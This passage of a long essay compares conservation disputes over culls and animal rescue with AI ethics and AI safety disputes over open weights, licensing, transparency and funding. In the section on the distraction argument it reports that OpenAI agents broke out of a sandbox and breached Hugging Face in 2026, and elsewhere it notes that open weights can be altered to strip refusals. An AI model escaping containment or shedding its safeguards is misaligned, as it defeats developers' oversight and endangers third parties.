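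The Fund for Animals, a New York group, threatened to sue shortly before the first drop, and the service agreed to wait for the hearing. The group's best legal argument was that US law forbids killing migratory birds without a permit. The service had none because the responsible agency did not think accidental deaths required one. The service applied for a permit and got it. On 29 November 2001 Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle refused to stop the project, and the helicopter treated the eastern islet in December.

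In the Los Angeles Times' *Court Lets U.S. Kill Island's Rats*, Michael Markarian of the Fund for Animals said his group had not asked the court to spare the rats. It had argued that the government was breaking environmental laws. The group opposed killing rats, but US law gave it no way to bring that objection before a judge. Agencies can also fix procedural flaws, and this one did so within weeks. The Italian officials, by contrast, faced criminal charges that took three years to resolve.

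Prosecutors accused one opponent, a Santa Barbara bus driver named Rob Puddicombe, of sailing to the island in an inflatable boat and scattering pellets of vitamin K, which counteracts the poison. Rangers found nearly five pounds of them. The pellets were a real threat to the plan because a few surviving rats could have undone it. Kate Faulkner, the park's chief of natural resources, later said the last thing the park needed was a project that got only 99.9% of the rats. The Los Angeles Times' *Anacapa Island thrives after rat eradication* reports that Puddicombe's companion pleaded guilty and a court acquitted Puddicombe.

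The Fund for Animals appealed but dropped its case in August 2002. In return, the service let it send independent observers to the second phase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group Drops Suit Over the Poisoning of Anacapa Island Rats* (2002). Faulkner said that the project would have gone ahead without the settlement, so the service gave up little. The two sides agreed to share information about the killing because they couldn't compromise on the killing itself.

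The helicopter treated the other two islets in November 2002. The team then trapped for more than 21,000 trap-nights and caught no rats. The average share of murrelet eggs that hatched rose from 42% to 80%, and nest predation fell from 52% to 7%. The captive mice bred well after their release, and their numbers returned to or exceeded earlier levels. The whole campaign cost about $1.8 million, including monitoring and legal fees, compared with the $700,000 that newspapers had reported in 2001.

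The objectors were right that the poison would kill other animals. Searchers found 94 dead birds of 16 species and presumably missed others. A laboratory tested 63 of the dead birds and found the poison in 59. The rufous-crowned sparrow, a seed-eater that stays on the island all year, suffered most. Surveys in 2003, 2004 and 2005 found none on the western islet, although bad weather made those surveys unreliable. A 2008 survey found two pairs. Howald and colleagues expect the losses to be temporary. They are probably right about most species, but two pairs after five years is weak evidence that the sparrow will recover.

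Puddicombe also doubted that the rats had reduced the murrelet population, and asked how far back the service wanted to take the island, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animal Activist Finds Himself in Rat's Nest of Legal Trouble* (2002). The hatching figures are fairly good evidence that the rats had reduced it, and the gains lasted. Audubon's *Birds Return to a Rat-Free Island* gives a nesting success of 85% for 2003 to 2010. His second question has no scientific answer. Conservationists chose an island with murrelets over one with rats, and the evidence shows only that they succeeded in getting it.

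### Barred owls in the Pacific Northwest

The US plan to shoot barred owls is harder to defend because the killing may never end. Barred owls are native to eastern North America and spread to the west coast in the twentieth century. They are bigger and less picky about food than the northern spotted owl, a threatened species that lives in old forests, and they drive it out. In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a strategy that would let trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California.

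The best evidence that this would work comes from an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues published in 2021. They removed barred owls from parts of five study areas. Spotted owl numbers fell by about 0.2% a year in those parts and by about 12% a year in the parts they left alone. At those rates, a population of 1,000 would shrink to about 980 in ten years with the shooting and to fewer than 300 without it.

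Opponents can accept these results and still object. The shooting stopped a decline but did not bring the spotted owls back, and new barred owls fly in from the surrounding forest as soon as it ends, so the suffering would recur every year with no end date. Opponents also say that shooters working at night will sometimes kill spotted owls by mistake, since the two look alike. They point out that logging had already destroyed much of the old forest. It is also debatable whether barred owls are invasive, since they flew west on their own, though changes that settlers made to the landscape may have helped them.

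Animal welfare groups sued in federal court. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a resolution to cancel the strategy, and the Senate rejected it 72 to 25 in October 2025.

The owl plan is easier to carry out in part than the Anacapa drop. Managers can shoot in some forests and not in others, and can stop after five years if the results are poor. Barred owls would survive as a species either way. But a spotted owl population that loses 12% a year may not survive a long lawsuit. In Italy, too, delay hurt the conservationists' cause but not the objectors'.

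### Open-weight models

The dispute over open-weight models is one of the closest parallels in AI to a cull, because a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that users can change the weights so that the model no longer refuses any request. Developers can put filters around a model that runs on their own computers, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out.

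AI safety researchers study open-weight models mainly as a misuse problem, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. AI ethics researchers write more about who is liable and accountable when such a model does harm. Many people who worry about concentrated power see open weights as a remedy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights let outsiders check a model's properties and spread the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies.

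The two communities do not divide neatly over open weights, though. Safety researchers need them for some of their work, such as studying a model's inner workings, and the Singapore Consensus lists safety research among the benefits of open weights. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, argues that openness makes AI safer, and compares the question to the long argument over publishing security tools that attackers can also use. Some critics of the AI industry, however, doubt that "open" releases democratise very much. The Anacapa dispute lacked this kind of overlap, because no animal rights group needed the poison.

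Much of the disagreement over releasing open-weight models depends on how capable the model is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The report makes that claim only about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and adds that the answer depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Someone who favours open release of today's ordinary models may not disagree with someone who opposes open release of a model that could help make a biological weapon.

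*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers would share more capable models when tests show that doing so is safe and restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. One objection is that someone has to set the tiers, and a company that wants to keep its model closed could use safety as an excuse.

Restriction may also achieve little unless it is complete. If one developer holds back a model and another publishes an equally capable one a few months later, the restriction has only delayed access to those capabilities. The Singapore Consensus says that open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. A delay of several months could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix software or prepare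 for an attack, so a partial restriction is worth more than a partial eradication.

Culls and open-weight AI models also differ in who can settle the matter alone. In Italy, three groups that opposed the action could halt a national programme. With open weights, a single developer who wants to go ahead can make everyone else's caution much less useful by releasing a model. Although a lawsuit can delay a cull, it can't retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied.

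### Licensing and liability

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before they train or release the most powerful models. Existing liability law lets them build without permission but makes them pay if they break the law or cause harm. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and many people who fear catastrophe liked the idea. Critics, including many in AI ethics, replied that the biggest companies would help write the rules and could use them to keep out smaller rivals. They wanted regulators to enforce existing laws on discrimination, fraud and consumer protection.

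Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find a similar difference in the two fields' research. AI ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold companies accountable, while AI safety papers focus more on making systems reliable throughout their life.

Both preferences make sense given the harms each community has in mind. Someone who loses a job to a biased hiring system can sue the company responsible, and the threat of more lawsuits may change what companies do. But that threat is much too weak when a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth. A company with $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it. Licensing can miss smaller harms, because an agency that checks a few giant models for dangerous abilities may never look at the cheap, ordinary software that wrongly denies people a loan.

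A country can, however, require approval before release and still allow lawsuits over harm. Drivers need a licence and still pay for the accidents they cause. The two approaches conflict when approval protects its holder from being sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Food and Drug Administration approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it upheld damages for a patient injured by a drug, even though the agency had approved the drug's label. For AI ethics advocates, the important clause is therefore the one on whether approval is a defence in court. Safety advocates could give way on that clause without losing the check before release.

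Licensing does conflict with open weights, though. If an agency required developers to monitor their models' users or withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a model covered by that rule. The dispute over licensing is therefore partly a dispute over open release, and exempting models below a capability threshold would help with both.

### Secrecy and public audit

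AI ethics researchers have long worked on openness about AI systems. They developed model cards, short public documents about how a model performs and for whom, and methods for auditing systems for bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the AI ethics papers discussed institutional transparency. Some people in AI safety want certain facts kept secret, because a thief could misuse a stolen model and a detailed account of how a model helps people make a weapon could help someone make one.

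Transparency and security conflict less than they seem to, because they usually concern different information. A public audit of a hiring system needs its error rates for different groups of applicants, which would not help a terrorist. A company can protect its model's weights from theft without hiding what data it trained on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list a lack of transparency about data as a concern shared by AI ethics and AI safety, although ethics researchers look for stolen or abusive material and safety researchers look for what a model has memorised.

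Where both sides do want the same document, they can split access to it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the Anacapa settlement, which gave the Fund for Animals observers on the island but no control over the helicopter.

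An AI ethics advocate could reasonably find that inadequate. The company decides what to black out, and "trade secrets" can cover a great deal that has nothing to do with safety. People harmed by a system also can't check a report that only an official may read. These are good reasons to want an independent review of the redactions, and a safety advocate has no obvious reason to object.

### How these disputes compare with a cull

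| Decision | Can people undo it? | Does doing part of it help? | Who can settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning an island's rats | No | No | A judge, or someone who saves a few rats |
| Shooting barred owls | Largely, by stopping | Yes, forest by forest | A judge |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Yes, by publishing only less capable models | Any developer with a comparable model |
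| Licensing developers | Yes, by changing the law | Yes, alongside liability | Nobody |
| Disclosing safety details | No | Yes, by showing them to an auditor | The company that holds them |

In AI policy, only the open release of the most capable models comes close to forcing a choice like the Anacapa drop, where the rats had to die for the murrelets to live. Even with open release, the parties are not choosing between two kinds of victim. A rule that holds back a dangerous model takes some freedom from its would-be users and leaves more power with the developer. These losses are serious, but regulators can make up for some of them by other means, such as giving outside researchers supervised access.

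The remaining dispute is over models that one side thinks dangerous and the other does not. Moral argument won't resolve many of these cases, but testing might. The Singapore Consensus recommends judging an open-weight model by what it can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, since attackers will do the same. Developers can run this test before they publish the weights, while they can still decide not to.

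## Competition for attention and money

Two movements can fall out even when they share the same values and no decision forces a choice between their aims, because both appeal to the same donors, journalists and officials. If a woman leaves £1,000 to an animal hospital, a nature reserve loses out only if she would otherwise have left the money to it. The reserve loses nothing if the hospital's appeals bring in people who would never have given to conservation. It is therefore hard to check whether a rival cause is to blame for a movement's shortage of money, because that depends on what would have happened without the rival.

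### What it costs to rescue an animal

On 24 March 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 10 million gallons of crude oil. Rescuers caught 357 sea otters and took them to treatment centres, at a cost of $18.3 million. Of these, 123 died in captivity, 37 went to aquariums and other permanent homes, and 197 returned to the sea. In *Catastrophes and Conservation* (1991), James Estes, a biologist at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, estimated that the effort saved at most 222 otters, which comes to more than $80,000 each.

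The true cost was probably higher. Rescuers had implanted radios in 45 of the released otters, and by the following spring 22 of those were dead or missing. If the other released otters did as badly, only about 100 survived the winter, at a cost of about $145,000 each. That figure could be too high, since some of the missing animals may have had faulty radios. But many of the captured otters may not have needed rescuing, since about 70% were clean, lightly oiled or of unknown condition.

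Searchers found 878 dead otters, and Estes cited data suggesting that this was about one in five of the dead. That implies about 4,400 deaths, so the rescue saved at most about 5% of the affected otters. He thought the money would do more good if spent before a spill, on reducing the risk of one and building up threatened populations.

The whole campaign against rats on Anacapa Island cost about $1.8 million, so the $18.3 million spent on the otter rescue could have paid for ten such campaigns. The rescue therefore looks like terrible value to a conservationist, but the comparison does not show that it took money from seabirds. Exxon paid for the rescue because it had caused the spill, and it would hardly have spent the money on island conservation instead. An animal advocate could add that people owed the otters help because people had oiled them, whether or not the population was in danger.

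Rescuing individuals can also be good conservation. In June 2000 the ore carrier Treasure sank off Cape Town, and its oil threatened around 40% of the world's African penguins, a species already in decline. Rescuers cleaned about 19,000 oiled birds and released roughly nine in ten. They also caught about 19,500 clean penguins, drove them hundreds of kilometres east and let them swim home while the oil cleared. Penguins that nest together on a few islands are much easier to catch than otters scattered along a coast. The species was also in enough trouble that the survival of individual birds mattered to it, the exception Soulé allowed in 1985.

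There is little good data on how donors choose between conservation and animal welfare. The best-known annual estimates of American giving put environmental and animal charities in a single category, so they can't show whether one gains at the other's expense.

### The distraction argument

In AI, the complaint about competition is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI products already cause, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. They argue that AI companies' reports on existential risk "misdirect regulatory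 attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example is a set of voluntary promises that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023, which they call toothless. On this account, the companies gain because regulators worry about future machines and leave today's products alone.

The argument can be made without accusing anyone of bad faith. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors, starts from the fact that people and institutions have limited attention. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic fear could draw attention away from less dramatic ones. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate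 problems.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation. It is also said to let companies steer public discussion towards the future, and to lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

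Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which probably increased the fear as well. Even if fear attracted investment, some of the money could go towards fixing present problems. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but the point about ChatGPT is still a good one.

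Calling something a distraction also assumes that it matters less. Whether hearings on human extinction from AI are a good use of time depends on whether the danger is real, not on whether they displace hearings on biased software. Hanna and Bender think the danger is a fantasy, but that view is harder to defend than when they wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The breach was far less serious than extinction, but it means AI systems have now escaped their developer's control.

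### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The best test of the argument is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI causing catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. People in the first study rated what AI could cause, those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

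The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant at the 5% level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which makes some results look significant by chance.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
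| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and if anything slightly more worried about what AI can already do. People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and asked each person every question instead of a random one. Study 3's results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The paper's title is a little too confident, but any loss of concern is probably small.

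A more basic limitation of the ratings is that participants didn't have to choose between the two dangers. Someone could give both nine out of ten, but an editor can't put two stories in the same slot on the front page. Participants also read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the distraction argument is about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, and notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

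A much smaller survey, by someone taking an AI safety course, asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias. Those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. Students who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias and gave more support to policies against it, and those who answered the bias questions first were no less concerned about safety. With only 82 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, and the survey could easily have missed a small distraction effect. Students are also not typical of the public.

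Campaigners on existential risk may have a selfish reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about existential risk mobilised them least and messages about jobs and children most.

### Journalists' and officials' time

Public attention to people working on AI's present harms seems to have held up. After extinction from AI became news in spring 2023, Google searches for Bender, Timnit Gebru, other AI ethics researchers and the main AI ethics organisations mostly stayed level or rose. An AI governance researcher whose own views were closer to AI safety tried to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches on present harms, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation),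 searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and those for copyright by 0.3, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

This is weak evidence. The estimates are right only if no unmeasured factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news. The data also stop in 2023. And a reader who saw Bender's name in a story about extinction might look her up without learning anything about wrongful arrests.

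The distraction argument is more directly about officials' time. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects linked to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, because an engineered pandemic would cross borders, while the effects of a biased hiring system usually stay within one country. An AI ethics advocate might reply that sending present harms to other forums is the very thing they object to.

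President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, is evidence to the contrary. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so both communities lost what they had gained from it.

A cause can get more attention even as its share shrinks. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on technology, and only one is about AI, on biased software. After a year of headlines about extinction, it still holds ten hearings, but four are about AI, two on catastrophe and two on bias. Bias has gone from all of the AI hearings to half of them, but the number of hearings on it has doubled. The three added AI hearings have replaced hearings on other technology subjects.

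The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, thinks something like this happened. In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He thought it had failed both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. He wrote that since the 2023 order, the two coalitions had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he used to hold the opposite one, but nobody has measured how legislators spend their time as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion.

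*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that the harm also runs from AI ethics to AI safety, because US officials who dislike AI ethics have come to distrust the word "safety" altogether, which makes it harder to interest them in existential risk. That is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, surveys of public concern could not detect this kind of competition.

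### Money for each field

AI safety has far more philanthropic money than AI ethics, going by published figures. The best list of AI safety donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that itself makes grants. Many of its figures are estimates. The last row shows Humanity AI, the coalition of ten foundations, for comparison.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
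|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| **Total for AI safety** | **about 570** | **about 1,850** |
| Humanity AI (a fifth of its five-year pledge) | | 100 |

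By these totals, AI safety would get about 18 times as much as AI ethics in 2026, but that ratio is not reliable. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and some grants are counted twice because one funder gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November 2026. Humanity AI provides only some of the money for AI ethics, since universities and civil rights groups pay for much of that work out of general budgets. Part of Humanity AI's pledge will also go to other subjects, such as the arts.

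The funding gap is probably still large. Humanity AI awarded $8 million in the first grants from its shared fund and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). A single Coefficient Giving grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more than four times that $8 million.

There is much less evidence that one field took the other's money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation promised the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, a few months after the surge of alarm about extinction, it added $1.33 million over three years. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the alarm could have reduced funding later, but Humanity AI's pledge followed in 2025. The two fields also have mostly different donors. AI safety depends heavily on a few technology fortunes,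 above all that of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, while AI ethics draws on long-established foundations such as Ford, Mellon and MacArthur. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that nearly all the big AI safety funders had been giving to the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had brought in little money from new donors.

A few donors fund work across the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. The Future of Life Institute gave $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both causes. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes a $2 million grant to the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, for work on national security.

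Money can buy attention, though, so the funding gap may matter even if nobody diverted any money. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The $10 million is more than Humanity AI's entire first round of shared grants. The coverage may well include present harms, but a funder's interests can influence which stories reporters have time to pursue.

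Real competition for donors may be about to start. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The figure comes from an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees hold about $370 billion for charity and might give away a tenth of it each year. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Most of this money will probably go to other causes, such as health, but even 1% of $40 billion is $400 million, four times Humanity AI's yearly average. Many of the new donors have not yet chosen their causes.

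People in AI ethics have reason to be wary of this money even if offered a share, because it comes from the companies they criticise. Some AI safety funders worry about the same thing. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Another risk, TNW points out, is that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies.

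## How the dispute over compassionate conservation hardened

The dispute over compassionate conservation is the clearest example in conservation of an argument about culls turning into an argument about the people on the other side. Supporters offered compassionate conservation as a way to bring conservation and animal welfare together, but within about ten years its name had become a label for one side. Most of the exchange took place in *Conservation Biology* and *Biological Conservation*, so anyone can follow how it changed from one article to the next.

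### From meeting place to manifesto

*A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate* (Coghlan and Cardilini, 2022) traces the movement to a 2008 workshop at the University of British Columbia and a conference at Oxford on animal welfare and conservation. Early supporters mainly wanted conservationists to use methods that don't kill or hurt animals. Ramp and Bekoff (2015) noted in *Compassion as a Practical and Evolved Ethic for Conservation* that people had long seen animal welfare as an obstacle to conservation.

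The article that drew most of the criticism came three years later. *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* (Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues, 2018) set out four principles. The best known is "first, do no harm". The others are that individual animals matter, that an animal's value does not depend on whether it is rare, native or useful, and that people in conflict with wildlife should examine their own behaviour first.

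They also named three habits of thought that they believed made conservationists callous. Instrumentalism treats animals as means to an end. Collectivism puts the species before its members. Nativism holds that species belong only where they evolved or where they arrived without modern humans' help. A conservationist could accept the four principles as ideals, but naming these habits was a criticism of the whole profession.

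The article was less absolute about killing than many readers thought. Wallach and colleagues admitted that sparing animals might sometimes endanger a species, and offered "only a brief reflection" on what to do then. They wrote that some choices have no right option, and that a compassionate person has to bear the pain of making them. Oommen, Cooney and colleagues (2019), in *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation*, nevertheless took the article to mean that people should not kill animals for any reason.

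The critics had some basis for this reading. In a 2018 interview with *The Atlantic*, Wallach discussed Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where introduced house mice eat albatross chicks alive. She asked what gave people the right to decide which animals on the island should live.

### The best argument on each side

The strongest part of the case against culling is that people who kill thousands of animals to save a species should at least find out whether the killing works. Wallach and colleagues cite a review of Australian culls of medium-sized and large wild mammals, in which 68% of the programmes did not monitor the results and fewer than 3% followed basic experimental design. In *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) add that when killing is routine, nobody has much reason to pay for research into alternatives.

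The 2020 article also rightly notes a gap in a common argument against compassionate conservation. Critics often reason that killing is acceptable because it is sometimes necessary to protect biodiversity. That conclusion follows only if people may do whatever protects native species as long as the victims are not human, which is a further moral premise. Callicott's 1980 essay faced the same difficulty over humans, and figures on recovering birds can't resolve it.

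Poor monitoring, however, is a reason to monitor culls better, and some well-monitored culls have worked, as on Anacapa. Wallach and colleagues also argue that biodiversity includes all life, so conservation should protect all life. But biodiversity usually means variety, and one more mouse adds almost nothing to the variety of life, while the loss of the last Tristan albatross would reduce it permanently. A duty to protect all life also gives no guidance when one animal is eating another.

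Gough Island is the critics' strongest example. Hayward, Callen and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation*, point out that mice would still live across most of the world if people removed them from one island, whereas species cannot coexist peacefully once one of them is extinct. Since people also brought the mice there, I think this defeats an absolute rule against killing. It does not defeat a rule that allows killing only as a last resort, because that rule could permit poisoning the mice.

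In 2021 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and its partners dropped poison over the whole island, but a camera filmed a live mouse that December. Both sides could cite the outcome, since many mice had died and the albatrosses were still in danger.

Hayward and colleagues also accuse the movement of inconsistency, because some supporters want dingoes to control Australia's foxes and cats. People who stop poisoning dingoes and let them hunt do less harm themselves, but those who move dingoes to a new place to kill or terrify foxes intend that harm, and a fox may well suffer more from a dingo than from a bullet.

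Oommen and colleagues, several of whom work in India, objected to Wallach and colleagues' praise of the country for its animal protection laws, its general ban on hunting and the survival of nearly all its large carnivores. They replied that nearly 80% of Indians over 15 are not vegetarian, and that people eat little meat partly because so many are poor. Mobs have killed members of minorities whom they accused of slaughtering cows. India still has rules against killing stray dogs, although rabies kills an estimated 20,000 people there a year.

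This is a reminder that the poor often suffer for other people's kindness to animals. Some of the evidence is weaker than it seems, since vaccinating dogs controls rabies better than killing them does. Wallach and colleagues replied in 2020 that nationalists who attack people over cows are using the animals as symbols, which is the opposite of showing the animals compassion.

### From culls to motives

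Writers in the dispute also began to explain why their opponents held their views. Driscoll and Watson (2019), in *Science denialism and compassionate conservation*, warned that ending the killing of invasive species would cause more extinctions and degrade land, but their title described their opponents' state of mind. Griffin, Callen and colleagues (2020), in *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology*, looked to the psychology of empathy for an explanation. The table shows what each group said about the other and the support it offered.

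| Article | What it says about opponents | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Wallach and colleagues, 2018 | Attachment to historic native ecosystems may owe more to "xenophobic ideology" than to science | Ecologists now think ecosystems change more than they once believed |
| Driscoll and Watson, 2019 | Ruling out culls of invasive species is science denial | Evidence of the damage these species do |
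| Hayward and colleagues, 2019 | The movement's Sydney centre is an animal rights group "posing as" a scientific one | Its main members also belong to an animal protection group, Voiceless |
| Oommen and colleagues, 2019 | The approach is aligned with "fundamentalist, divisive ideologies" | Violence over cows in India |
| Griffin and colleagues, 2020 | Supporters are "immune to arguments" that killing some animals saves more | Research on empathy and moral dilemmas |
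| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | Objections express human exceptionalism, the belief that humans have a separate and higher moral status | Analysis of the critics' arguments; surveys linking that belief to racism and sexism |

None of this helps anyone decide whether to poison the mice on Gough Island. The Sydney researchers' membership of Voiceless shows that they care about animals, which they had never hidden. The surveys on prejudice found a correlation, so they don't show whether a particular ecologist is prejudiced, and a prejudiced person can still be right about whether to poison the mice. In *Emotion as a Source of Moral Understanding in Conservation*, Batavia, Nelson and colleagues (2021) later traced the critics' distrust of emotion to an old convention about gender. That may be good history, but a critic who thinks empathy leads to bad decisions still deserves an answer.

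The two sides used similar insults. In 2018, Wallach and colleagues warned that conservation risked becoming "a form of fundamentalism", and a year later Oommen and colleagues used nearly the same word against them. Wallach and colleagues also revived Regan's phrase "environmental fascism", though they conceded that the comparison might look overwrought.

The charge of denialism probably did the most damage. Coghlan and Cardilini explain that it puts opponents in the same class as people who deny climate change and cannot be reasoned with. It is also partly a category error. A supporter of compassionate conservation might ignore good evidence on whether fox control helps marsupials, but someone who thinks it is wrong to kill foxes for that purpose is making a moral judgement, not denying a scientific finding. Munro, Steer and Linklater (2019), in *On allegations of invasive species denialism*,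 agreed that scientists should challenge real denialism but thought accusations of it needed scrutiny too.

The dispute escalated in 2020, when *Envisioning the future with 'Compassionate Conservation'* (Callen, Hayward and colleagues) called the movement the most significant new threat to biodiversity conservation. Callen and colleagues concluded that applying "do no harm" to everything conservationists do would rule out captive breeding, fences, contraception and relocating animals. Their best example is the black-footed ferret, which was extinct in the wild in 1987. Breeders have since raised more than 8,000 ferrets, and fed them thousands of prairie dogs and hamsters. Bekoff had questioned that practice in print, so the concern had some basis. Much of the rest was extrapolation, as Callen and colleagues acknowledged, and they urged less radical supporters of the movement to make their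 position clear.

Coghlan and Cardilini (2020), in *Compassionate conservation deserves a morally serious rather than dismissive response*, objected to the tone of the criticism. Callen and colleagues replied with eight questions, some of them excellent. They asked whether the movement regards animals as the moral equals of people, and whether it could name a practice that had both saved biodiversity and reduced total harm.

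Coghlan and Cardilini's 2022 review is the fullest attempt to sort out the quarrel. They found 52 distinct criticisms of compassionate conservation in 11 articles and examined 33 closely. They judged that some were confused and that others assumed what they needed to prove. For example, saying that sparing foxes is unjust because it costs too much assumes that a fox's life counts for little. But they also told supporters to say more about hard problems, such as the suffering that predators cause and how to weigh animals against people. Both reviewers had signed the 2020 article on personhood, so they were not neutral, although these concessions make the review more credible.

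The two sides also meant different things by compassion. Critics say conservation is already compassionate, because the people who kill animals feel sorry for them and try to do it quickly. Supporters agree that many of these people feel sorry but deny that this makes the killing compassionate. Coghlan and Cardilini compare this to welfare policy. A politician who cuts off payments to the long-term unemployed may feel real sympathy for them, but opponents will still call the policy heartless.

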